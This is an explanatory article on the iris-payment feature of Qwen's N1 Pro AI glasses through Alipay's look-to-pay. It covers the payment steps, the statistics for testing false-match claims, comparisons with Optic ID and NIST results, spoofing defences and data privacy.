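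The false match limit in the test was also looser than Alibaba's, which is at least ten times stricter than one in 100,000. When Mi and colleagues tightened the limit from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the rate of missed matches rose from 1.2 to 5.2 percent for clear pictures of both eyes at the same gaze point, and from 13.3 to 40.5 percent for unrestricted pictures. If Alibaba's system meets its stated limit and still rarely refuses its owner, it must do considerably better than the best single-picture methods in this test, or control the conditions more tightly.

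The results suggest that a wearer rejected by the glasses could first try pushing the frame back into its usual place, opening their eyes fully and looking in the same direction relative to the frame as at enrolment.

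## Paying with the glasses, step by step

The iris check is one step in look-to-pay (看一下支付), Alipay's service for paying by looking at a merchant's code or payment device through AI glasses. Other glasses with this service mostly recognise the wearer by voice, but the N1 Pro can use the iris instead. The other payment steps are largely the same.

At the October launch, Qwen used paying a café bill as an example, 紫牛新闻 reported. The wearer starts a payment, looks at the merchant's QR code, checks the payment details and nods. The payment goes through once the iris check succeeds. Qwen has not published fuller instructions for the N1 Pro, so the best guide to the details is what Alipay has published for other glasses.

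### Look-to-pay on earlier glasses

Alipay introduced the service in China on augmented-reality glasses made by Rokid, a Chinese company. Owners linked their Alipay account in Rokid's app, then started and confirmed payments by voice, according to Finextra's *Alipay embeds payments into AR glasses*. Alipay said a payment took seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds with a phone.

Ant International, Ant's overseas business, took the idea abroad through Alipay+, which connects e-wallets in different countries to merchants. In June 2025, Alipay+ (2025) announced the "world's first" e-wallet payment on smart glasses, made in Hong Kong with Meizu's StarV Snap and the AlipayHK wallet. The same announcement mentioned Alipay's earlier launch with Rokid, so the "first" can only apply outside mainland China. Alipay+ calls its version GlassPay, and Rokid (2026) announced it for two of its models in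 January 2026.

To pay, wearers can also look at the device with a glowing blue ring that phone users tap at the till. According to a description carried by Tiger Brokers, the first AI glasses to support this method were the X3 Pro, from the Chinese maker RayNeo.

The clearest published procedure is the one for Huawei's glasses, in 17173's *支付宝宣布华为AI眼镜支持看一下支付 3步搞定 承诺被盗即赔* (2026). The owner first binds the glasses to Alipay and records their voice. Each payment then takes three steps:

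1. The wearer double-taps the AI key on the glasses or says "pay 10 yuan".
2. The wearer looks at the merchant's QR code or the blue-ring device, and the glasses recognise it.
3. The wearer says "confirm payment" or double-taps the AI key again.

Payment by blue ring may have been added later than payment by code. 17173 listed both in June 2026, but IT Home listed the blue ring among the new features in Huawei's update of 25 July.

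Alipay says these payments verify that the device is the owner's and that the owner is operating it. But if the wearer double-taps both times, Alipay has no voice to compare, so the identity check must rest on something else, perhaps the authentication in Huawei's HarmonyOS system, which 17173 mentions but does not explain.

| Step | Huawei's glasses | N1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol | Record the owner's voice | Enrol the iris (procedure unknown) |
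| Start | Speak or double-tap | Unknown |
| Look | QR code or blue ring | QR code; probably also the blue ring |
| Agree | Say "confirm payment" or double-tap | Nod |
| Prove identity | Voice, if the wearer speaks | Iris |

In the spoken version, saying "confirm payment" both expresses consent and gives Alipay a sample of the wearer's voice. On the N1 Pro, the wearer consents with a nod, and a separate iris check replaces the voice check.

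### Binding the glasses and enrolling the owner

The owner starts in the glasses maker's phone app, which opens a page inside Alipay. In the voice version, this page shows text for the owner to read aloud, and the maker's software passes the recording to Alipay, according to Alipay's developer guide. If the phone does not have Alipay, the maker's app should prompt the owner to install it.

GlassPay adds two steps, according to Alipay+'s documentation. The owner must prove their identity before recording their voice and set a payment limit before the binding is complete. The identity step matters because a biometric check can only show that the wearer is the person who enrolled. If a thief with the owner's glasses and unlocked phone could enrol their own iris, even a perfect iris check would approve the thief's payments.

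On the N1 Pro, the glasses must at some point photograph the owner's iris. Several things about this are unknown:

- how the owner proves their identity before enrolling
- whether a second person can enrol on the same pair
- whether the owner must also record their voice
- how the owner replaces or deletes an iris template

The owner can undo the binding. GlassPay users can unlink their glasses in the wallet app or the glasses maker's app, and Alipay+ recommends this if the glasses are lost. Alipay's developer guide describes a similar function for look-to-pay. After the glasses are unlinked, Alipay refuses any payment attempted with them and asks for a new binding. An N1 Pro owner who loses the glasses should look for this option on their phone first, even if they trust the iris check.

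### Starting the payment and finding the code

When the assistant recognises a request to pay, it checks that the glasses are bound and opens Alipay's software on them. The outward-facing camera then searches for a code. The assistant also sends Alipay the recording of the request, presumably to give the voice check more speech to work with.

In most look-to-pay systems, the wearer "looks" by turning their head until the code is in the camera's view, so the glasses do not need to track where the eyes are pointing. Eye tracking could help the N1 Pro when two codes lie side by side or the counter is crowded, and Sina Tech heard in September that the glasses would use eye tracking to find the payment device. Qwen's own example mentions only a QR code, but earlier Qwen glasses could already pay by blue ring.

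It is also unclear how an N1 Pro wearer starts a payment. RFID世界网 reported that the iris check lets the wearer pay without speaking, which is more private than a voice command. If so, there must be a silent way to start, such as a button or one of the blink shortcuts.

Failures should be audible. Alipay's developer guide gives the following prompts for the voice version, here in shortened translation:

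| Problem | Prompt |
|---|---|
| The camera cannot read a code in time | Scan timed out |
| The code is not one that Alipay can pay | Invalid code, scan an Alipay collection code |
| The owner has unbound the account | Bind the account again |
| The amount is too high | Over the limit, pay with Alipay on the phone |
| The account has too little money | Insufficient funds |
| The payment runs into an error | Pay on the phone |
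| Alipay cannot tell whether the payment went through | Result unknown, check with the merchant |

None of these prompts covers iris recognition. The N1 Pro needs at least one more, for when the eye does not match or the camera cannot see it clearly, but the wording is unknown. It would help if the glasses distinguished the two cases, because a wearer can push up a slipped frame but can do little about a stored iris template that no longer matches.

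### Learning the amount without a display

Some codes contain the amount, so the wearer only has to confirm it. A printed code on a shop counter is usually the same for every customer, so the wearer has to supply the amount. In GlassPay, the wearer says it aloud and can correct a mistake by saying a different figure.

Completely silent payment therefore works best when the code or the till supplies the amount. With a printed code, an N1 Pro wearer would presumably have to speak or take out their phone, even though the iris check doesn't require speech.

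Rokid's glasses confirm the transaction on their display, according to Inside Retail's *Paid in a blink*. The N1 Pro has no display, so its speakers are the obvious way to give the amount. 紫牛新闻 reported that the wearer confirms the "payment information" (付款信息) before nodding, but did not say how the glasses present it or whether it includes the payee's name.

Spoken amounts are easy to mishear in a noisy shop. In Mandarin, 14 (*shísì*) and 40 (*sìshí*) are the same two syllables in reverse order. The iris check cannot prevent this mistake, because the right person is still paying. Wearers who are unsure of the amount should not nod to approve the payment.

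Paying the wrong person is a bigger problem, because a fraudster can stick their own QR code over a shop's. The risk is familiar enough that the Chinese online insurer ZhongAn has a policy for users of WeChat Pay, Alipay's main rival, covering money they should have received but lost because criminals swapped their collection code.

The glasses would read such a code. Alipay would find a valid account, the amount would be right, and the owner's iris would match. The only warning would be an unfamiliar payee, and Alipay+ mentions the amount but not the payee's name in its published steps for GlassPay. If the N1 Pro does not read out the name, its wearer is less likely to notice the fraud than someone paying on a phone that displays the name.

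A careful wearer can check the payee in Alipay on the phone, or ask the cashier whether the money has arrived. The blue-ring device is probably safer than a printed code, because replacing a powered device on the counter is harder than adding a sticker.

### Proving identity and confirming

After the wearer says "confirm", GlassPay compares characteristics of the speech with those recorded at enrolment, then completes the payment. Noise can interfere with this check, and the wearer has to speak in public. The N1 Pro avoids both problems, but its camera needs a clear view of the eye.

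The nod that confirms a payment has to be deliberate. People also nod when they greet a cashier or answer a question, so the glasses presumably accept a nod only for a short time after presenting the payment details.

It is less certain when the glasses check the iris. 紫牛新闻 reported that the payment completes after the nod if the check succeeds, which suggests a new check for each payment. Sina Tech's source said in September that wearing the glasses was enough to verify identity. That could mean the glasses check the iris when the owner puts them on and rely on the result until the owner takes them off.

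If every payment requires a new identity check, a stranger who picks up the glasses would have to pass it to pay. If the glasses check identity only once each time they are put on, security also depends on detecting when the owner takes them off. Alipay's developer guide requires an unfinished payment to stop when the wearer removes the glasses, but this rule does not specify how long an earlier identity check remains valid.

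Zhidongxi found the iris payment fresh and novel in its review on 凤凰网, so at least one outside tester had access to the feature by launch. IT Home's launch report, also on 凤凰网, calls the iris check "financial-grade" (金融级) but doesn't name a test or standard.

### Getting the result, and paying when the check fails

GlassPay shows the result on the glasses' display. The N1 Pro would have to announce it, and the Alipay app should list the payment.

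The most important prompt is "Result unknown", which can appear when the payment has gone through but the confirmation has not reached the glasses. A wearer who tries again at once may pay twice. The merchant's records or the Alipay app will show whether the first payment succeeded.

No public source gives the N1 Pro's limit per payment or per day. GlassPay users set their own daily limit, and the developer guide shows that look-to-pay has one too but doesn't give the figure. A low limit caps the loss from any failure of the iris check, including unforeseen ones.

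Qwen has not said what happens after a failed iris check. The glasses might allow several attempts, switch to a voice check or refuse the payment. If they switch to voice whenever the iris check fails, a thief only has to beat the voice check, so the iris check adds convenience but little protection.

Alipay on the phone is the dependable fallback, and the developer guide refers users to it after several kinds of failure. GlassPay also needs a phone with an internet connection unless the glasses can connect by themselves. N1 Pro owners will therefore probably need to carry a phone even when they pay by iris recognition.

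### Alipay's pledge to compensate theft

When look-to-pay came to Huawei's glasses, Alipay pledged to compensate users for stolen payments (被盗即赔). 17173 mentioned no conditions when it reported the pledge, such as a maximum amount, a deadline for claims or a standard of proof. It is unclear whether the pledge also covers iris payments on the N1 Pro. Owners may want to look for the terms in Alipay before relying on the pledge.

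The definition of theft matters because it clearly covers a stranger paying with someone else's glasses, but may not cover a payment to a fraudster's code that the owner approved.

Commercial insurance makes a similar distinction. A separate ZhongAn policy for payment accounts, including Alipay accounts, covers losses after criminals steal a password or a security tool such as the linked phone. It excludes money the owner actively transferred to someone else and losses through gross negligence. Alipay's pledge may have different terms, but a wearer can't be sure it covers a payment they approved with a nod.

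A strong identity check may also make some claims harder, because if Alipay has a record that the owner's iris matched, the owner will have more trouble showing that someone else made the payment. That is fair if false matches are as rare as Qwen says, though it would still be unfair to anyone charged because of one.

### GPASS and the division of work

Look-to-pay runs on GPASS, Ant's software framework for wearables. Ant launched GPASS at the 2025 Bund conference and presented an operating system based on it, LingDevice OS 1.0, in July 2026. The system supports voice checks, iris and eye-movement functions, and gestures made with a ring, according to 紫牛新闻's *聚焦WAIC｜蚂蚁GPASS首次展示LingDevice OS 1.0，开放AI可穿戴设备可信服务能* (2026). Glasses makers can adapt it to their own products instead of writing every part themselves.

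On 11 September, Ant released 灵影 (Lingying), an upgrade of GPASS that is an operating system and open platform for AI glasses and similar devices. 钛媒体's *蚂蚁GPASS面向AI眼镜等新终端开放Agent底座* (2026) reported that its functions include trusted identity, isolation of data on the device and a way to trace who authorised an action. 灵影 is probably the Chinese name for LingDevice OS, or a later version of it, because both are upgrades of GPASS for the same kinds of device and both names begin with the syllable "ling".

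Zhou Zhifeng, speaking for Ant, said the company does not make hardware and would offer the platform to chip companies, device makers and developers. The glasses with LingDevice OS that Ant exhibited in July were a reference design for other companies to build on.

Qwen developed the iris check with GPASS, but the N1 Pro does not necessarily run Ant's operating system. The division of work mainly affects whom an owner asks for help. Alibaba handles cases where the camera cannot see the eye, and Alipay handles disputed payments.

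### When an AI agent pays

With look-to-pay, the user is present for each purchase and approves a specific amount. An AI agent could instead buy things later with permission the user gave in advance, such as an instruction to order lunch every weekday for up to 40 yuan. An iris check could confirm who gave that instruction, but not whether each order follows it.

Ant announced a separate system for such cases, APASS, at the Bund conference. It registers agents and checks who each one is, whom it represents, what it may do and whether its behaviour is trustworthy, according to 财经网's *蚂蚁集团发布APASS，为智能体交易提供身份与风控服务* (2026). The café payment with the N1 Pro needs only the simpler check, because the wearer approves the bill on the spot.

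### Were these the first glasses with iris payment?

On the evening of 10 September, the Guangzhou newspaper 新快报 suggested in a headline that Qwen's pair might be the world's first AI glasses to support iris payment (*千问新款AI眼镜首次曝光，或成全球首个支持虹膜支付AI眼镜*, 2026). The article offers no evidence that they are the first in the world. It says only that the new product might introduce iris recognition "for the first time", which could mean the first time for Qwen.

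Ant International had already added iris authentication to GlassPay. It tested the feature with AlipayHK and named Xiaomi and Meizu as its first partners among glasses makers, Electronic Payments International reported. The check compares more than 260 feature points and looks for signs of a live eye, according to Fintech News Singapore.

Visitors to the Singapore Fintech Festival could see a demonstration of iris payment in November 2025, ten months before the Qwen preview. Siew (2025), in *Smart glasses can now scan your iris to pay for things*, described glasses that prompt the user by voice to register and scan their eyes. Siew says the technology launched in Hong Kong in June 2025, but the announcement that month mentioned only voice checks, so the date is probably for the launch of GlassPay as a whole.

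Alipay+ also lists iris authentication on GlassPay's product page, where it calls GlassPay "one of the first" payment services for smart glasses. Another version of the page, Alipay+'s *Smart meets style*, has "the world's first" instead. Neither phrase refers specifically to the iris check.

The N1 Pro was therefore not the first pair of glasses to demonstrate iris payment, but it may be the first to go on sale with the feature. GlassPay's documentation describes only a voice check, and no Xiaomi or Meizu model is known to have gone on sale with an iris check.

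## Testing the claim of fewer than one false match in a million

No public test supports the claim of fewer than one false match in a million, which Sina Tech reported in September and Qwen repeated at the October launch of the N1 Pro.

The launch reports give no sample size and name no laboratory or certificate. By early December, neither Qwen nor Ant was known to have published a test report. The security functions in the Qualcomm chip can protect the stored data and the calculation from tampering, but they don't make two irises easier to tell apart.

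It is also unclear whether Qwen's figure applies to a single comparison or to the whole identity check. If it applies to a single comparison and the glasses make ten comparisons during one payment, a stranger's chance of being falsely matched could be as high as one in 100,000 per payment. 紫牛新闻 referred to the false match rate of the identity check (核身误识率), which suggests that the figure covers the whole check.

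### What a test would have to show

To test for false matches, a laboratory compares the irises of different people and counts how often the system accepts the wrong person. Suppose it makes n independent comparisons and finds no errors. If the true false match rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

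(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and p is the 95 percent upper bound. To lower the bound to one in a million, the laboratory needs about three million comparisons with no false matches, or about 4.7 million with one.

That would show only that the rate is below the limit. Measuring the rate itself requires at least 30 errors, by a common rule of thumb, or about 30 million comparisons if the rate is one in a million.

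A laboratory can make three million comparisons with 2,450 people by comparing everyone with everyone else, which gives 2,450 × 2,449 ÷ 2 = 3,000,025 pairs. A company of Alibaba's size could recruit that many volunteers. But the pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 2,449 of them. One person with an unusual iris can therefore affect thousands of comparisons, and if the group includes nobody like that, the test won't show the effect of such irises.

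For example, suppose the camera photographs one person in 5,000 so badly, perhaps because of a drooping eyelid, that the resulting template matches one stranger in 100. About two pairs in 5,000 include such a person, so the false match rate over the whole population is at least

2 ÷ 5,000 × 1 ÷ 100 = 4 in a million

That is four times the stated limit. Three million independent pairs would produce about 12 false matches, and the laboratory would almost certainly notice the excess. But a group of 2,450 volunteers has a 61 percent chance of including nobody with the problem, in which case the test could easily find no errors.

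For strictly independent pairs, the laboratory could use each person only once and would need six million people, which no maker is likely to recruit. A good report instead gives the numbers of both people and comparisons, with the uncertainty calculated from the number of people.

Mi and colleagues tested headset cameras on 166 people, who form only 13,695 different pairs. That is too few to establish a rate of one in a million, and taking more pictures of the same people wouldn't help because it adds no new pairs.

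A maker can also extrapolate from a smaller group by measuring how much their irises differ, fitting a curve to the results and using the end of the curve to estimate how often false matches occur. Testing fewer people is cheaper, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve where there are hardly any data. A change in image quality can also make the estimate badly wrong. In the earlier calculation for low-resolution pictures, a threshold that gave one false match in a million with good pictures could give one in 2,000 with poor ones.

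The most convincing evidence would be an independent test of the N1 Pro as sold, with wearers of different ages, indoors and outdoors. It would report how many false matches occurred and, at the same threshold, how often the glasses failed to recognize their owner.

### One owner, or ten million people

If the claim is true, a stranger who finds an N1 Pro has little chance of paying with it. With five tries, the stranger's chance of success is at most about five in a million, the same as for someone with five guesses at a random six-digit code.

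Qwen has not said how many failed attempts the glasses allow. With 100 tries, a stranger's chance of a false match could rise to one in 10,000. The real chance is probably a little lower, because the stranger presents the same eyes each time and the tries are not independent.

Relatives are more likely than strangers to pick up the glasses. Family resemblance should matter less in iris recognition than in face recognition, because much of the fine texture of the iris forms by chance, and even identical twins have different irises.

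All these cases are verification, since the glasses compare the wearer with one owner. The same error rate would be far too high for identification in a large database. If Alipay searched ten million iris templates to find out who was paying, it would make ten million comparisons, and at one false match in a million it would falsely match about ten people. To limit false matches to one search in 100, it would need a false match rate of about one in a billion per comparison.

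Look-to-pay doesn't need such a search, because the owner has already bound the glasses to one Alipay account. The same figure would be much less impressive for a till that recognises any customer.

### How often the glasses refuse their owner

Qwen has not published the false non-match rate. If it were 2 percent, the glasses would fail to recognize their owner at one payment in 50. For someone who pays three times a day, that would happen about every 17 days, which is tolerable if a second try works.

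A second try may not help much, because glasses that have slipped will still be in the wrong place a second later. Two refusals in a row would therefore probably happen more often than once in 2,500 payments, which is the rate if refusals were independent.

The false non-match rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between people. A rate of 2 percent could mean that every owner is occasionally refused, or that the check works for 49 out of 50 owners and never works for the other one. People who cannot enrol, perhaps because of an eye condition, usually aren't included in the rate, so a test report should count them separately.

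Because both error rates depend on the same threshold, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports them together in *IREX 10*, its ongoing test of iris recognition software.

The table shows the trade-off for an invented system, with the threshold given as a share of differing bits. The figures for strangers use the classic statistics for iris codes and assume that each comparison tries seven tilts. The figures for the owner assume that new codes differ from the template in 22 percent of their bits on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

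| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Owner refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 in 1 billion | 9.1% |
| 0.33 | 1 in 3.5 million | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 1 in 29,000 | 1.0% |

The middle setting meets Qwen's claim. Relaxing the setting to 0.36 cuts refusals by more than two-thirds but lets strangers through about 120 times as often. The strictest setting also meets the claim, with a much lower false match rate, but it refuses the owner at one payment in 11.

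Almost any maker can therefore get below one false match in a million by tightening the threshold. It is harder to do this while still accepting the owner, and Qwen has not said how often the glasses refuse their owner. That rate is much easier to measure than the false match rate. By the rule of three, 150 independent attempts by rightful owners without a refusal would put its upper bound at 2 percent. Qwen almost certainly has this figure, because it could hardly have chosen a sensible threshold without it.

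### Imitations of an eye

A false match rate measures how often the system mistakes a stranger's own eye for the owner's, so it doesn't cover presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera an imitation of the owner's eye, such as a picture. A good imitation has the owner's iris texture, so the software may correctly match it to the template. A stricter matching threshold would do little to stop this and would reject the real owner more often.

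In May 2017, a few weeks after Samsung began selling the Galaxy S8, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, showed that an imitation of the owner's eye could unlock the phone. The phone's false match rate was irrelevant because the imitation had the owner's iris pattern. The case is old and doesn't show whether the N1 Pro can be fooled, since its sensor and software are different.

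The defence is a liveness check, which tries to confirm that the eye in front of the camera is alive. It can test for small movements, changes in the pupil, or the way light reflects from a wet, curved surface. Many systems now make this decision with a neural network trained on real and imitation eyes.

The international standard for testing such defences is ISO/IEC 30107, and its third part covers testing and reporting. Testers make several kinds of imitation and present each kind many times. They report three main results:

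- the share of each kind of imitation that the liveness check takes for real
- the share of real eyes that it takes for imitations
- for a complete product, the share of imitations that get past both the liveness check and the matching

The results for each kind of imitation matter because an average could hide one that nearly always works. By the rule of three, a kind that fails in all 150 attempts could still succeed up to 2 percent of the time.

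The standard sets no pass mark, so advertising a product as "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" tells buyers little unless the maker also gives the error rates and the kinds of imitation used in the test.

No such test of the N1 Pro is publicly known. The launch reports don't mention a liveness check, though the glasses may well have one. Biometric Update's *Ant unveils Alipay+ GlassPay smart glasses with iris biometric authentication* reports that Ant's earlier iris payment for GlassPay includes a check meant to stop photos, videos and 3D masks. GlassPay also uses GPASS, so Ant could have reused the technology. But the description of the GlassPay check comes from its maker and includes no error rates, and the N1 Pro may not perform the same way.

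A presentation attack takes more preparation than trying on a lost pair of glasses, because the attacker also needs a usable image of the owner's iris. For most owners, a stranger or acquaintance trying on the glasses is more likely. Owners whom a thief has reason to target face a greater risk of a presentation attack and have good reason to keep the payment limit low.

### Apple's figure for Optic ID

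The closest well-documented comparison is Optic ID, the iris check in Apple's Vision Pro headset, which can also approve payments. Apple says in *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* that the chance that a random person could unlock the headset is less than one in a million. It gives the same figure for face recognition and less than one in 50,000 for a fingerprint.

The figures for Optic ID and the N1 Pro look identical but may measure different things. Apple gives the chance that the wrong person gets in, but its wording doesn't make clear whether that means in one try or in the five that Optic ID allows before it requires a passcode. If the figure covers all five tries, the rate for each must be about one in five million. If it covers only one, five tries would raise the chance to as much as five in a million.

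Apple says more than Qwen about the conditions that affect false matches. A false match is more likely when the user enrols only one eye, an option for people who rely on a dominant eye, according to Apple's *About Optic ID advanced technology*. Qwen has not said whether both eyes must match on the N1 Pro. Apple also warns that twins and siblings are more likely to fool its face recognition, but gives no such warning for Optic ID.

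Optic ID reduces refusals in two ways. It updates the stored template after successful checks, so it works better in different light and with different pupil sizes. After the first check, it also tracks whether the eyes remain visible to the cameras and relies on this for later approvals, so the wearer doesn't need a new iris comparison for every purchase. The N1 Pro may work the same way, though Qwen has not confirmed that.

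Apple developed the software with more than a billion images from participants in many countries and included a network for detecting imitations, according to its *Optic ID matching security*. A large image collection helps in building a system but doesn't measure its accuracy. Apple's three support documents give no sample size for the one-in-a-million figure and no false non-match rate. On the public evidence, Apple's figure is also a manufacturer's claim, though Apple explains it more fully.

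### What NIST has measured

NIST runs large, independent tests of iris-matching software, but it uses stored images and doesn't test complete products. In 2018, it reported results for 46 matching algorithms from 13 developers, tested on about 700,000 iris images collected in the field. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 100,000, the best algorithm for verification rejected the right person in 0.57 percent of comparisons.

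At the same false match limit, the headset method of Mi and colleagues rejected the right person about nine times as often as the conventional iris camera, even with clear pictures of both eyes at the same gaze point. Without restrictions on gaze or picture quality, it did so about 70 times as often. The people, software and selection of pictures also differed, so the camera doesn't explain the whole gap. Even so, a good result from a conventional iris camera can't replace a test of glasses.

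NIST's current test, *IREX 10*, covers only identification. The software searches for a person among 500,000 enrolled people, and NIST sets the threshold so that one search in 100 returns a wrong person. That works out to roughly one false match in 50 million comparisons, much stricter than Qwen's figure. Even so, the leading algorithm in 2020, from the French company Idemia, missed the right person in 0.51 percent of searches, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia iris recognition algorithm tops leaderboard in NIST biometric accuracy testing*.

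Neurotechnology's *IREX 10 Evaluation* reports that by May 2026 the company's own algorithm was the leading one, putting the right person at the top of its list in 99.83 percent of searches with both eyes and 99.58 percent with one. This is an easier test than Idemia's because the right person only has to come first, and the match doesn't have to pass a threshold. The improvement since 2020 is therefore smaller than the two companies' figures suggest.

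| | Task | False matches | Right person missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 Pro | Verify one owner with glasses | Below 1 in 1 million | Not published |
| Optic ID | Verify one owner with a headset | Below 1 in 1 million | Not given by Apple |
| NIST, 2018 | Verify one person from stored pictures | 1 in 100,000 comparisons | 0.57% |
| IREX 10, 2020 | Find one person among 500,000 | 1 in 100 searches | 0.51% |
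| IREX 10, May 2026 | Rank the right person first among 500,000 | No threshold | 0.17% with both eyes |

The NIST results make Qwen's claim plausible. Irises differ enough that, with good pictures, software can keep false matches well below one in a million and still find nearly everyone. But the results don't show that a tiny camera in a spectacle frame can take such pictures, or that a chip in the glasses can run equally good software. NIST runs its tests on server processors and allows up to two seconds to turn each picture into a template.

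Poor pictures cause many of the remaining misses. In NIST's data, discarding the worst 1 percent of searches reduced the miss rate by almost 20 percent. NIST presumes that many of these people were blinking, moving or looking to one side, as people also do at a till. Scanning both eyes helps only moderately, because a blink usually spoils both pictures.

The N1 Pro can retake a bad picture, which the software in NIST's test could not do, but only a trial can show whether it does so quickly enough for a queue of customers.

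### Trials of the finished glasses

Zhidongxi praised the novelty of the iris payment in its review on 凤凰网, written after a week with the N1 Pro. The review doesn't report how many payments, failed checks or repeated attempts there were, or whether anyone other than the owner tried to pay.

Even a week without errors would have limited value as a measurement. If the reviewer had made 50 payments without a refusal, the false non-match rate could still be as high as 6 percent. A review can detect only a very high false match rate. If 100 colleagues each tried on the glasses once and the check rejected them all, the false match rate could still be as high as 3 percent, which is 30,000 times the rate that Qwen claims.

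A reporter for the Chinese technology site DoNews also tried both N1 models at the launch event and found them lighter than they looked. The reporter's article, published two days later, describes voice commands and eye tracking but not iris payment. It reports that Qwen requires users to confirm important actions such as payments. This requirement limits accidental purchases but does not affect the accuracy of the iris check.

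Owners can measure how often the glasses refuse them by recording each attempt, the light, whether they were wearing contact lenses and whether the frame had slipped. After 100 or 150 payments, they will have a useful estimate for their own eyes and habits.

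## What to ask about eye, camera and health data

The N1 Pro collects four kinds of data worth asking about before enrolling: the iris template, a record of where the wearer looks, pictures from the outward-facing camera, and health readings. Alibaba has described how the glasses send photographs to its servers but has said much less about the other three, and the launch reports don't mention where the iris template is stored.

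| Data | What Alibaba has described | Open at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Iris template | An iris check with chip-level security | Where it is, who holds it, how to delete it |
| Gaze | The assistant uses it to tell what the wearer means | Whether anyone keeps a record |
| Outward pictures | Glasses, then phone, then possibly Alibaba's servers | How long the servers keep them |
| Health readings | AI reports, with the wearer's permission | Where the history is and how to erase it |

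Only the row on outward pictures applies to the standard N1. For the other rows, readers can check the privacy policy in the glasses app and any iris terms that Alipay shows at enrolment.

### The iris template

The iris template could be stored on the glasses, the phone or a server. If it is only on the glasses, a thief has to attack each pair separately, and an owner who replaces the pair must enrol again. A server copy makes replacement easier, but one breach could expose every owner's template. An owner couldn't detect an upload from data usage, because a classic iris code with its mask is only 512 bytes.

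Alipay already compares fingerprints on the user's device and probably compares voices on a server. Under its fingerprint terms, the phone stores and compares the fingerprint, and Alipay keeps no copy. For payment by voice, Alipay's developer guide describes a channel that carries sound and video from the glasses, and it links the identity check to other cloud services, so Ant's servers probably compare the voices. The iris check could work either way, but Qualcomm's involvement suggests that the comparison happens on the device, since security in the chip matters most when the comparison happens there.

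Under the fingerprint terms, the user also cannot revoke a payment approved by fingerprint and is responsible for the result. If the phone's matching was at fault, the user has to complain to the phone's maker. Under similar terms for the iris, the victim of a false match would have to complain to Alibaba, which makes the glasses, and it isn't clear how that would fit with Alipay's pledge to compensate theft.

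Ant's overseas business has promised encryption for its own iris check on other companies' glasses. Marketing-Interactive's *Ant International’s iris authentication feature a world-first in smart glasses* (2025), a sponsored article, mentions a personal encryption key for each user and quotes an executive at the glasses maker Meizu on encrypted storage. It doesn't specify where the data is stored or who holds the key. Apple's *Optic ID & Privacy* states that only a protected part of the headset's chip has the key to the iris data, which never leaves the headset or goes into a backup. A buyer of the N1 Pro should look for a statement as specific as Apple's.

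A separate question is how to delete the iris template. Unlinking the glasses from Alipay stops payments but may not erase the template, which matters to anyone who sells the glasses or sends them for repair.

### What the Qualcomm chip can protect

凤凰网 reported that the iris check uses "chip-level" biometric security from Qualcomm, but did not name the specific function. The term usually refers to an isolated part of the processor with its own memory and keys. Other software can receive the match result but cannot read the iris template. With this design, a malicious app on the glasses could not copy the template or forge a match.

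That leaves several things outside the wall:

- pictures of the eye, if they pass through ordinary memory on the way in
- any copy of the template on a phone or server
- the gaze record, photographs and health readings, unless Alibaba protects them in the same way
- enrolment itself, if a thief with the owner's unlocked phone can register a new eye

The pictures are a concern on the N1 Pro because one camera module serves both the iris check and eye tracking. *Trade-offs in Privacy-Preserving Eye Tracking through Iris Obfuscation* points out that estimating gaze often requires raw pictures of the eye, which contain the iris texture. Anyone who obtained sharp tracking pictures could compute a new template from them, even if the chip protected the original. The study compares ways of obscuring the texture. Eye tracking works with fairly coarse pictures, so Alibaba could blur or shrink them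 before they reach the tracking software, but it has not said whether it does.

### The record of where the wearer looks

界面新闻 reported an example from Apsara in which the N1 Pro identifies the exhibit a wearer is asking about. To do this, the glasses need only the direction of the wearer's gaze at that moment. But if they kept a record of gaze for months, it would list the products, people and passages of text that held the wearer's attention.

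DoNews called privacy the biggest weakness of the eye tracking and the always-on sensing. Its reporter argued that where people look, for how long, and how their pupils change are themselves biometric traits. The article also said gaze has commercial value because a look at a product can lead to a shop and a payment, and Alibaba's group and partners offer both. That gives Alibaba a reason to keep gaze data, though nothing published shows that it does.

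Keeping the coordinates on the glasses would only partly solve the problem. To explain a dish on a menu, the assistant needs a picture of the line or its text, and large AI models normally run on servers. If the glasses send a server a close crop of that one line, the crop still reveals what the wearer was looking at.

Some kind of history probably exists already. Alibaba Cloud says that the proactive services on Qwen glasses learn the wearer's preferences and behaviour patterns and combine them with time, location and surroundings. It is unclear whether the N1 Pro also uses gaze for this. The useful controls would be a switch that turns off eye tracking but leaves the iris check on, and a button that clears the history.

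### Photographs, calls and maps

Alibaba's servers can enhance the wearer's photographs, but the launch reports do not cover whether the wearer can keep photographs off the servers or how long the servers store them. According to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*, Meta keeps media that certain features send to its cloud for 30 days, then deletes it automatically. Wearers of Meta's glasses can also turn off cloud processing.

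During a payment, Alipay's software uses the outward camera too. In its developer guide, Alipay tells glasses makers to grant the software several sensitive permissions by default, so a wearer may never see a prompt for them. They include access to the camera, stored files and the phone's status, from which the software can read a device identifier. The guide covers the voice version of look-to-pay, and the arrangement with Qwen may differ, but an owner should expect two companies to hold data about a payment.

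Alibaba's terms for individual functions are more concrete. Alibaba updated them in April 2026, and they cover later models as well as those on sale at the time. The phone call terms allow Alibaba to copy the owner's contacts to its cloud, in encrypted form, and to fetch them again each time the owner enables calling. The owner can delete the contacts in the phone app under glasses settings > service apps > phone. The navigation terms require the precise location, and the map company Amap provides the service. The iris check needs deletion instructions at least as clear as those for contacts.

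### Always-on scene sensing

The low-power chip in both N1 models reads greyscale frames all day without taking photographs or recording video. DoNews and 凤凰网 report that when the chip detects a cue, the glasses wake more powerful chips in stages and check other evidence, such as the sound in the room or a train booking. The glasses then carry out a task the wearer set up earlier.

The removable battery's 272 mAh is about 1.05 watt-hours at a typical 3.85 volts. At the reported 5 milliwatts, nine hours of greyscale sensing would use

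9 h × 0.005 W = 0.045 Wh

or roughly 4 percent of that battery, not counting the stronger chips when they wake. Battery life therefore gives the wearer hardly any reason to switch the sensing off.

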